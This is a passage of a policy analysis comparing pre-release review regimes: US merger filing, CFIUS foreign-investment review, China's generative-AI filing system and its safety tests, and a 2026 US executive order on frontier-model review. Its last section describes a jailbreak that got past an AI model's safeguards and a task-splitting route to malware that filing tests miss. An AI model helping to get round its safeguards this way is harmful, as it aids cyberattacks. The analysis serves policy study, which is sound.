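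If companies choose a structure in order to avoid filing, the agencies may disregard it under their own rules and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. But the agencies would have to show that the companies intended to avoid filing, and the companies can point to other reasons. A licence is quicker than a merger, and the buyer doesn't take on the start-up's debts or legal disputes. Nvidia can also say that Groq still exists and that its engineers were free to leave. It is less clear whether Groq can still compete without them. In a similar case in 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that hiring Inflection's staff and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger it could review, and then cleared the deal.

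Even without a filing, the US agencies can challenge an acquisition under the Clayton Act. The National Association of Attorneys General article argues that courts have long considered a company's future ability to compete, and that an AI start-up with few sales could matter greatly under that test. It also accepts that licensing and hiring can help a technology reach customers. A court would still have to agree that an acquisition took place.

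Official interest grew in 2026. In January, FTC chairman Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine these talent acquisition deals for attempts to avoid merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to both agencies, asking them to block or reverse any deals that broke antitrust law. Senator Warren's office (2026) noted that Scale AI had cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors within weeks of its deal with Meta.

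In September, the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the DOJ was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid review (Reuters, *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department opened the inquiry shortly after the deal and had since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc adds that the DOJ could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

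A fine for failing to file would hardly deter a company of Nvidia's size. At the 2025 maximum, a year in violation would cost it about $19 million, or 0.1% of the price of the licence. To do more than fine Nvidia, the department would need to win a case on the merits, and by then Groq's former engineers would have been working at Nvidia for years.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website on which developers publish and download AI models, in an ordinary acquisition for $12.9 billion. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote in October that the DOJ was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. A purchase of this kind and size is subject to the waiting period, and a second request would prevent Nvidia from closing until it had complied. The Groq deal involved no such wait, although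 its price was higher.

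## CFIUS review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of US businesses, and of some US land, for risks to national security. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and wait, but many foreign buyers may lawfully close a deal without notifying CFIUS, though the government can undo it later. According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), the committee's power to call in a deal never expires, so a buyer may have to sell a company it has owned for years.

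### Who sits on the committee and who has to file

President Ford set up CFIUS in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to block deals. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's reach to some minority stakes and property deals, and allowed the committee to require filings in some cases.

The Treasury chairs the committee. The other eight voting members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Agriculture Department joins for deals that involve farmland or food. The Labor Department and the Director of National Intelligence take part without a vote.

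Companies must file in two main situations. The first is when a foreign buyer acquires, or makes certain investments in, a US business that makes or develops critical technologies, which the rules define mostly by reference to export controls. The second is when a buyer at least 49% owned by a foreign government takes at least 25% of a US business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Companies must file at least 30 days before closing. The maximum fine for not filing is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

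All other filings are voluntary, and companies can choose between two forms. A declaration is a short form that the committee must answer within 30 days. The committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review of its own, or say that it can't reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. A notice is a much longer filing and starts a 45-day review. If the committee needs more time, it can open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.

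The committee itself can't prohibit a deal. If it finds a risk that no conditions would resolve, and the companies won't abandon the deal, it refers the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Unlike the antitrust agencies, the president doesn't need a court order to block a deal, and the statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that companies are entitled to see the unclassified evidence against them and respond to it.

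### What a cleared deal gets

A buyer that doesn't have to file can close the deal at any time, even during a review, unless the government orders it to stop. But the committee's silence doesn't protect the buyer, which gets safe harbour only when the committee formally concludes its work on the deal. After that, the government can reopen the deal only in special cases, such as when the companies gave false information or seriously broke the conditions of the clearance.

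CFIUS is hard to classify as either premarket approval or notify-and-wait, because if it stays silent the buyer may go ahead, but the permission remains provisional indefinitely. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 11 declarations on which it told the companies that it could not reach a conclusion, an answer lawyers call "the shrug". The companies can then close the deal without a safe harbour or file a full notice, which takes several more months.

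The safe harbour is the main reason to file voluntarily. Companies described only 51 of the 140 declarations the committee assessed in 2025 as mandatory. A buyer that plans to invest heavily in its new business, or to borrow against it, has good reason to find out first whether the committee objects to the deal.

### How refiling extends a fixed clock

The committee generally meets its own deadlines. It reported that it cleared 67% of the deals filed in 2025 in the first stage, which lasts 30 days for a declaration or 45 for a notice. Cases that went to investigation and finished there took a median of 91 days, almost exactly the length of the two 45-day periods combined.

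These figures exclude days when the clock was stopped. Three lapses in government funding between October 2025 and the end of April 2026 stopped it for more than 120 days in total. The longest, from 14 February to 30 April, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, but it stopped the deadlines for the whole committee. According to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the official statistics therefore don't show how long a filing actually took.

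Refiling can also make a review take longer than the 90-day limit suggests. If the 90 days are running out, the companies can ask to withdraw their notice and submit it again, which starts a new 45-day review. Most withdrawals come after the committee has told the companies that their deal poses a risk, and they want more time to consider the committee's conditions. They could refuse to withdraw, but then the committee might send the case to the president.

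| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notices | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 128 | 116 | 114 |
| Share of notices withdrawn and refiled | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Extraordinary 15-day extensions | 1 | 2 | 8 |

In December 2023, for example, the Japanese company Nippon Steel and US Steel announced a $14.9 billion deal for Nippon to buy US Steel. The committee's 90 days were due to end on 23 September 2024, and the president would then have had 15 days to decide, until 8 October. Instead, the committee let the companies withdraw and refile. The new 90 days ended on 23 December, and President Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025. Refiling delayed the final deadline by three months, from before the presidential election to after it.

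The official averages count each refiling as a new notice, so a deal that takes 180 days can appear as two notices that each met the deadline. Chinese buyers filed the most notices in 2025, but buyers from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* takes this as a sign that Chinese buyers refile more often.

Refiling rose even though the number of notices fell slightly. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes this to the shutdown backlog, the loss of experienced staff, and new security programmes that occupy the same few officials. The law firm also says senior officials at some agencies have become more willing to overrule their staff. Companies have sometimes had to refile late in the process, when their deal seemed to be heading for approval.

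The Treasury launched a pilot in 2025 to speed up reviews for investors it already knows. The pilot collects detailed information from them before they have a deal to file. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the full programme should begin in 2027. The law firm Covington says that taking part is a lot of work and that it has not yet seen the pilot make reviews quicker or more predictable.

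### Conditions attached to clearance

CFIUS scrutinizes its filings more closely than the merger agencies do. More than half of full notices to CFIUS go to a second-stage investigation, whereas about 2% of reported mergers receive a second request. These figures somewhat overstate the difference in scrutiny, because many harmless deals never reach CFIUS.

Few cases end in a prohibition. Companies filed 2,263 notices between 2016 and 2025, and presidents issued decisions on nine. The committee more often clears a risky deal on conditions set out in a mitigation agreement. An agreement might bar the foreign owner from seeing certain data, or require the company to keep a factory in the United States or continue supplying the military. In 2025 the committee attached agreements to 15 of the notices it cleared, about 7% of all notices filed that year. By Covington's slightly broader count, the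 share was 8%, compared with 15% in both 2022 and 2023.

The agreements generally have no end date, so they accumulate. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) found that the number in force grew from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022. At the end of 2025 there were 234, after the agencies terminated 23 during the year. GAO notes that the committee has agreed to check every two years whether each agreement is still needed.

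Monitoring relies heavily on people the company pays. In a sample of 19 agreements GAO examined, 17 required the company to hire particular staff, typically a security officer whom the government had to approve. Eight required an outside auditor or monitor. Sixteen gave officials the right to enter the company's premises, inspect its systems and interview its employees.

### Too many agreements for the staff

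GAO found that the agencies were struggling to monitor their agreements. The Defense Department wanted each officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but officers were handling about 27. Treasury officials thought they should generally visit a company at least once a year, but for many agreements they visited only about every three years. Energy Department officials said they sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of agreements in their own field because they lacked the resources.

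The committee also had no written procedure for deciding when to punish a violation. All members must agree on a fine, and officials told GAO that disputes had strained their resources and delayed action. The Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations and had carried out three by mid-2025. The enforcement procedure was still a draft, and the Treasury had not finished analyzing how many monitoring staff it needed. That August, GAO's *Treasury Priority Recommendations* still listed foreign investment among the matters needing the department's attention.

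The agencies have since inspected companies less often, making 79 site visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, visiting every company once would take almost six years. Covington attributes the drop to staff losses, new duties and early limits on travel and spending under the Trump administration, and doubts that the committee has become less interested in compliance. MLex (2026) contrasted the decline with a senior Treasury official's statements under Biden that companies should expect more visits and that the department had nearly doubled its monitoring team.

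The number of site visits is a crude measure of monitoring, because an agreement to keep making a component needs much less checking than one that protects a database. It also doesn't measure how much harm the agreements prevent. The committee publishes no figures on harm from deals it has cleared, and much of the relevant evidence is classified.

### Fines for breaking an agreement

CFIUS lists nine fines between 2018 and 2024 on its enforcement page, totalling about $91 million. The largest, $60 million, was against the phone company T-Mobile, which had signed an agreement in 2018 to get its merger with Sprint cleared. The committee found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and was slow to report some of the incidents.

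The committee announced the T-Mobile fine in August 2024, about three years after the last violation. BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) noted that the committee broke with its usual secrecy by naming the company. T-Mobile said technical problems had affected a few law enforcement requests for information.

Some other cases concern the monitoring system itself. At one company, the majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left nobody on the board to oversee compliance, and the company paid $8.5 million. In another case, a buyer submitted forged documents and signatures during the review. The committee fined it $1.25 million, the maximum at the time, and the deal collapsed.

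Many violations end with a warning letter. The committee says it generally reserves these letters for limited, accidental first offences with little potential for harm. Its published examples include a transfer of assets to a foreign-controlled company, in breach of an order. Outsiders cannot check the committee's assessment of the harm.

The annual report for 2025 discloses no fines, but Pillsbury cautions that this doesn't prove there were none. The committee's public list may be incomplete, since it describes four penalties in 2024 and Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* counts five.

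### Looking for deals that nobody filed

Because most filings are voluntary, the committee has staff who look for deals it was never told about. They use news reports, commercial databases, tips from the public and classified intelligence. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases and looked into 90 of them. The Treasury opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. In two other cases the companies filed after the Treasury contacted them but before it formally asked.

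CFIUS made 60 inquiries in 2023 and 76 in 2024, according to Wiley Rein. One important case began with a tip from the public. A Chinese-owned cryptocurrency company had bought land within a mile of an air force base in Wyoming that houses nuclear missiles, and in May 2024 Biden ordered it to sell.

The nine requests don't measure how many risky deals the committee misses. An unfiled deal doesn't necessarily involve evasion, because some buyers have no duty to file. The searches aren't limited to Chinese buyers. Covington has seen many inquiries about investors from allied countries, and says that an informal conversation is sometimes enough to answer officials' questions.

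The government may take years to undo a deal even after finding it. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, a US maker of video equipment, in 2020, and neither company filed a notice with the committee. According to Regulatory and Compliance's *Unsheathing Its Sword* (2026), Jupiter's products were in critical military and infrastructure systems. The committee stepped in four years after the purchase, and in July 2025 President Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter.

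CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026. Six days after it passed, the Department of Justice (2026) sued because Suirui still owned Jupiter. It was the first time the department had asked a court to enforce a presidential order of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) reports that the department also asked the court to put Jupiter under a receiver's control, and that the court agreed in May, when Suirui had owned the company for about six years.

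### TikTok and Musical.ly

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, bought the video app Musical.ly in November 2017 for a reported price of up to $1 billion. Musical.ly had its headquarters in Shanghai but was very popular with American teenagers. ByteDance was not required to notify CFIUS of the purchase and did not do so. In August 2018 it merged Musical.ly into TikTok and moved users' accounts to the combined app.

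CFIUS opened a review in 2019, after members of Congress raised concerns about censorship and Americans' data. On 14 August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets that supported TikTok in the United States, and gave it 90 days. The order was separate from his attempt to ban the app under emergency powers, which federal judges blocked.

By then Musical.ly no longer existed as a separate app, and TikTok had about 100 million American users. The order therefore covered all of TikTok's US business. ByteDance challenged it in court, arguing among other things that the government was using the purchase of Musical.ly to take away a business ByteDance had largely built itself.

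The committee extended the deadline to 4 December 2020 and then let it pass. The Biden administration put the court case on hold and negotiated over a mitigation agreement. ByteDance offered to keep American data on servers run by the US software company Oracle, let Oracle inspect its code, and give the government a say in who ran the US operation. Officials decided they could not adequately monitor the arrangement. The government later told a court that TikTok's software contained about two billion lines of code, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them.

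Congress eventually passed a special law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's US operation or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while negotiating a sale. A new joint venture took over on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and is supposed to retrain it on American data. Critics question whether this cuts the connection that originally worried the government.

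More than eight years passed between the purchase and this settlement. The government can cut off a hosted product quickly, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but changing a product's owner takes much longer once a business has grown around it. A mandatory filing in 2017 would have prompted a review while Musical.ly was still a separate app. But the committee could easily have thought a lip-syncing app harmless, and the safe harbour would then have made the deal much harder to reopen in 2019.

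### Nippon Steel and political bargaining

The law doesn't define national security precisely. It lists factors for the committee to consider and lets it add any others it finds appropriate. With a few exceptions, the law bars the committee from disclosing even that companies have filed. Critics object that vague standards, applied in secret, let politicians demand concessions that have little to do with security. The Nippon Steel case is the best evidence for this objection.

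Nippon Steel, a company from Japan, a close US ally, sought to buy US Steel and promised to invest in its ageing mills. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale. In March 2024, while the deal was still awaiting clearance, Biden said that US Steel should remain American-owned, and Trump promised to block the deal if elected. CFIUS failed to agree on a recommendation in December 2024. Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025, citing the security of the steel supply. The two companies sued, alleging that he had prejudged the case for political reasons.

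Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and approved the purchase in June. The companies signed a national security agreement that required $11 billion of investment by 2028 and gave the government a "golden share" in US Steel. The share allows the president to veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, and shifting production abroad. The committee's annual report doesn't name the companies, but it mentions one agreement that followed a new review of a deal filed in 2024 and prohibited in 2025.

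Some of these terms are less unusual than they look. GAO found that almost half of the agreements the Defense Department was monitoring at the end of 2022 were meant to secure supplies, and the supply agreements it sampled required the company to keep making a product and to warn the government of changes. A veto over moving steel production abroad fits that pattern, but it is hard to see how the term covering the company's name protects national security.

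The committee defends itself on the grounds that it considers only national security, must base any conditions on an analysis of each deal's risks, and has senior officials certify its decisions. Secrecy also protects the details companies must hand over about their owners, customers and technology, which competitors would like to see, and a full explanation of a decision could reveal what US intelligence knows about a buyer. The committee defends its discretion by pointing to the differences between cases. Treasury officials told GAO, for example, that they couldn't set criteria for when a violation requires enforcement, because each violation depends on its context.

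These are good reasons to withhold evidence, but weaker ones for withholding any explanation of why a deal was unacceptable in January and acceptable in June. The committee might have had a sound explanation, since the investment promises and the government's rights were stronger the second time. The public can't check this, and both presidents announced a position before they had a recommendation from the committee.

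Few cases reach a president, so Nippon Steel may be weak evidence about routine reviews, but similar bargaining seems to occur in less prominent cases. Covington describes a dispute among the agencies over foreign purchases of companies that are the military's only supplier of a part. A promise to maintain supply used to settle such cases, but negotiations can now become a broader argument over whether the deal serves the administration's "America First" goals. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published an August 2025 letter requesting a GAO review of whether considerations other than national security had begun to influence mitigation agreements.

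The golden share soon affected how US Steel ran its business. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop sending steel to its mill in Granite City, Illinois, for processing, after the administration reportedly warned that Trump would use the share to block the plan.

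## China's registration of public AI services

In practice, China's registration system for public AI services works as premarket approval. The written rule mainly requires companies to file information with a regulator, but a company can't lawfully open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the regulator has accepted its filing.

China regulates public generative AI services under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

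### How a filing became an approval

Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Those rules let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts, so the algorithm filing on its own is little more than a notice. The security assessment is the stricter requirement, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as something a provider must pass before deployment. The Measures set no deadline for the CAC's answer and don't treat silence as consent.

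Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies now make two filings. One describes the algorithm and goes to the national CAC. The other covers the generative AI service and goes first to the CAC's provincial office. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, the second filing includes the company's own safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. After the provincial office reviews this filing, the national CAC reviews it again.

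A service that passes gets a filing number, which the company must display with the model's name in the app or on its product page. Huawei's app store has added a check for the filing, so a company without one may be unable to reach customers through the store.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Matt Sheehan, who thinks regulators came to treat registration much like licensing, with Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observations that many firms only have to register their assessments with a local office. They may be describing different companies. Sheehan's description fits developers with their own models better, because they go through both rounds. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model can use a lighter local procedure.

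### What the tests measure

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, defines what counts as a safe answer, which the Measures leave undefined. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and built on a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally voluntary, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) calls it the de facto benchmark for registering large models. The numbers in the table come from CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

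| Test | Minimum material | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | Bank of 2,000 questions, of which testers draw 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, of which testers draw 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500, of which testers draw 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% clean |
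| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

The company must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and can't use the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It must then filter everything it collects. These steps affect what the model learns as well as what it says. They support the view in *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by the human rights group HRIC, that political requirements increasingly enter the design of Chinese AI systems.

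The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting separatism or terrorism, and spreading pornography or false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals such as defamation or loss of privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

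Each of the first 17 risks needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them about political and other prohibited content or discrimination. The company can distribute the other 870 questions in the bank among the risks as it likes.

The questions that a model should answer are meant to prevent excessive censorship. They cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model that refused to discuss China would fail, at least if the questions in the bank were reasonably varied.

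### Cyberattacks and weapons

None of the 31 categories mentions cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A company could include questions about them under terrorism, national security, or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard contains no instruction to do so. The section on malicious inputs covers attacks on the model itself, such as attempts to steal data from it.

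Adding a weapons category to the existing test would achieve little. A company could write just 20 questions about making weapons, the minimum for one of the smaller categories, in a bank of 2,000. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 20 would lose about one percentage point and could still pass easily. A 90% pass rate makes some sense for offensive or inaccurate text, where each answer usually does little harm, but much less for instructions that could help somebody kill thousands of people.

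The method is also a poor way to find dangerous abilities. Testers ask a question and judge the answer, but they aren't required to spend days trying to get around the model's safeguards, or to give it tools and see whether it can break into a network. A model could refuse every obvious request for malware in the test and still write it for a user who split the task into innocent-looking parts.

Some companies do more than the standard requires. When the CAC reported on its enforcement campaign in July 2026, it praised the developer MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Chinese officials evidently care about this kind of misuse, but the published filing tests don't measure how well a company prevents it.

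They also do not guarantee an outside review of later versions. After an important update, the company must repeat its safety assessment in-house. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to just one existing filing, although developers update their models far more often. Most updates probably never go back to the CAC for a full review.

### More services on the official lists

The CAC regularly publishes a list of the services that have completed a full filing. It also counts the apps and features that have completed the lighter registration with a local office.

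| Total by | Full filings | Lighter registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

All these figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The latest are in its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier ones appear in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

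The CAC completed about 20 full filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The lists don't show how many applications it refused, how many companies gave up, or how many were still waiting. They therefore can't show whether the CAC is keeping up with demand or how strict it is.

### How long companies wait

Beijing officials said at a February 2026 press conference that one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in China. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that a full filing takes three to six months and the lighter registration two to three.

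The two figures may not conflict. Beijing could be counting from when the company submits its file, while a consultant might include the weeks spent preparing it. Guidance from officials can also lead companies to do some of the work before the official count begins, as early meetings with the FDA can. Without the dates of individual applications, outsiders can't tell how much sooner companies launched.

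Some products took much longer to reach China. The CAC announced in July 2026 that seven AI services running on phones had completed their filings. One was Apple Intelligence, which Apple had launched in the United States in October 2024. Apple also needed Chinese partners and had its own commercial decisions to make, so the gap of more than 20 months isn't a good measure of how long the review took.

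### Internal use, foreign users and published weights

The Measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, an article from the law firm JT&N, give the example of a question-answering tool open only to a company's staff. Internal use, the first stage of release, therefore needs no filing, and a Chinese company can also offer a model abroad without filing it at home. The Measures allow the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they reach Chinese users without following the rules.

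The lighter registration is for apps that directly call a model that already has a full filing. The local office mainly needs to know who runs the app, which model it uses and how the operator will handle content problems. Writing new prompts or connecting the model to a company's documents doesn't usually require a full filing. Substantial retraining may, but Zhu and Lü say no public rule defines how much retraining requires one. China's regulators thus have the same difficulty with modified models that Carpenter and Ezell foresaw for an American agency.

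A larger gap is that the Measures regulate services that generate content and set no separate review for publishing a model's weights. A company that runs an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public normally needs a full filing. But someone who downloads the weights for private use isn't offering a public service, and a foreign company that runs them for foreign customers is outside the Measures. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Chinese law could still require filings from companies that offered the model to the Chinese public, but it had no comparable control over the model's use elsewhere.

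### The campaign against unfiled services

Many companies launched without filing, some because they assumed that their supplier's filing covered them. Zhu and Lü describe a company that had added an approved model to its product through an API. A local inspector told the company that the product needed its own filing or registration.

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign with failure to file or register as one of its main targets. By early July, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That is almost nine times the number of services and apps that had completed either procedure by the end of June, but the comparison exaggerates the problem. The campaign also covered weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material and deliberately corrupted training data, and the total doesn't show how many products lacked a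 filing.

The lighter registrations rose soon afterwards. Local offices completed 68 in May and June, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. Such a fast increase suggests that the campaign brought in companies that had ignored or misunderstood the rule, though the number of new apps may also have grown.

### Companions, agents and a possible AI law

Recent rules add duties for particular products. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Rules for AI companions, which imitate a person and may encourage emotional dependence, took effect in July 2026, and one companion service completed its filing in September or October.

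Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only producing text or images, are harder to fit into the system. It seems to cover some of them, because a public agent that uses a chatbot model also generates content, and the 2026 campaign removed or penalised some agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the system covers none, which seems too strong. But the filing tests check the content a model generates, so they could easily miss an agent that deletes a customer's files. Chinese authorities are working on a mandatory standard for agents, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026).

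China still has no general AI law. The State Council has had one in its legislative plan since 2023, and in July 2026 the government's economic planning agency said it would speed up the work.

### Using the Chinese record elsewhere

The Chinese system weakens the claim that any approval requirement would cripple an AI industry. The CAC accepted 497 full filings in the first ten months of 2026, and Moonshot says Kimi K3 comes close to the best closed models. But China's rule leaves developers free to use new models internally, sell them abroad and publish their weights. A safety review that covered those activities could delay developers much more.

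*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that the existing requirements could be extended to more severe threats. Much of the administration would be useful, since the CAC already has local offices and a system of filing numbers that app stores check. The tests would need more work. A company can quickly run 1,000 questions through a model, but finding out whether the model could help with a cyberattack takes specialists and realistic trials. The Chinese waiting times don't indicate how long that would take.

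The legal setting is even harder to copy. Article 1 of the Measures (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*) lists national security and the public interest among their aims, and under the standard, these include protecting the country's image. An American agency that withheld approval because a chatbot harmed the country's image would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

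Courts also affect how far a regulator can extend a rule. US companies and their trade groups persuaded judges to strike down the FDA's rule on laboratory tests and the FTC's longer merger form. Chinese companies can sue government agencies too, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and a company that sues the CAC will still need the CAC to accept its next product. The CAC could therefore turn a filing requirement into an approval requirement largely through the way it handled filings. An American agency would probably need a new law to do the same.

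## The 2026 US voluntary review of frontier models

In June 2026, without a new law, the US government came close to requiring approval for AI releases. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models and expressly ruled out licensing. By the end of the month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI had held back its newest models at the White House's request.

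### What Executive Order 14409 says

Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending government and other computer systems. Section 3, which covers the review, gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models exceed that threshold.

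The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often described them as coming before public release. The 30 days are also a maximum period of access, not a waiting period. Officials don't have to reach a decision by the end of the 30 days, and the developer doesn't have to wait for one. On paper this is weaker than notify-and-wait, since nobody has to file and officials get no power to object.

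Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But section 5 leaves intact any powers agencies have under other laws, and says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump was due to sign it in May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He reportedly called it off after several prominent technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

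*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads section 3(c) as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", an idea that had been circulating in Washington for weeks. It also points out that the section creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. The test is narrow, though, because under the order a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be covered for that reason alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety to security threats such as cyberattacks.

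### Three days on the market

Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company first gave a preview to selected institutions so they could prepare. Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the closer scrutiny that followed. One complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", as quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

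Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses.

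The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its ban on foreign nationals included those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

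The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Most of what is known about the government's case comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. On his account, the export control was a reluctant last resort.

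Anthropic's published statements don't mention such a request. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. It later tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

If that is right, withdrawing Fable hindered attackers very little, because they could have used the other models. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published its evidence. The comparison also can't show whether someone could have developed the method into something worse, which may have been the officials' concern.

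### The terms of Anthropic's return

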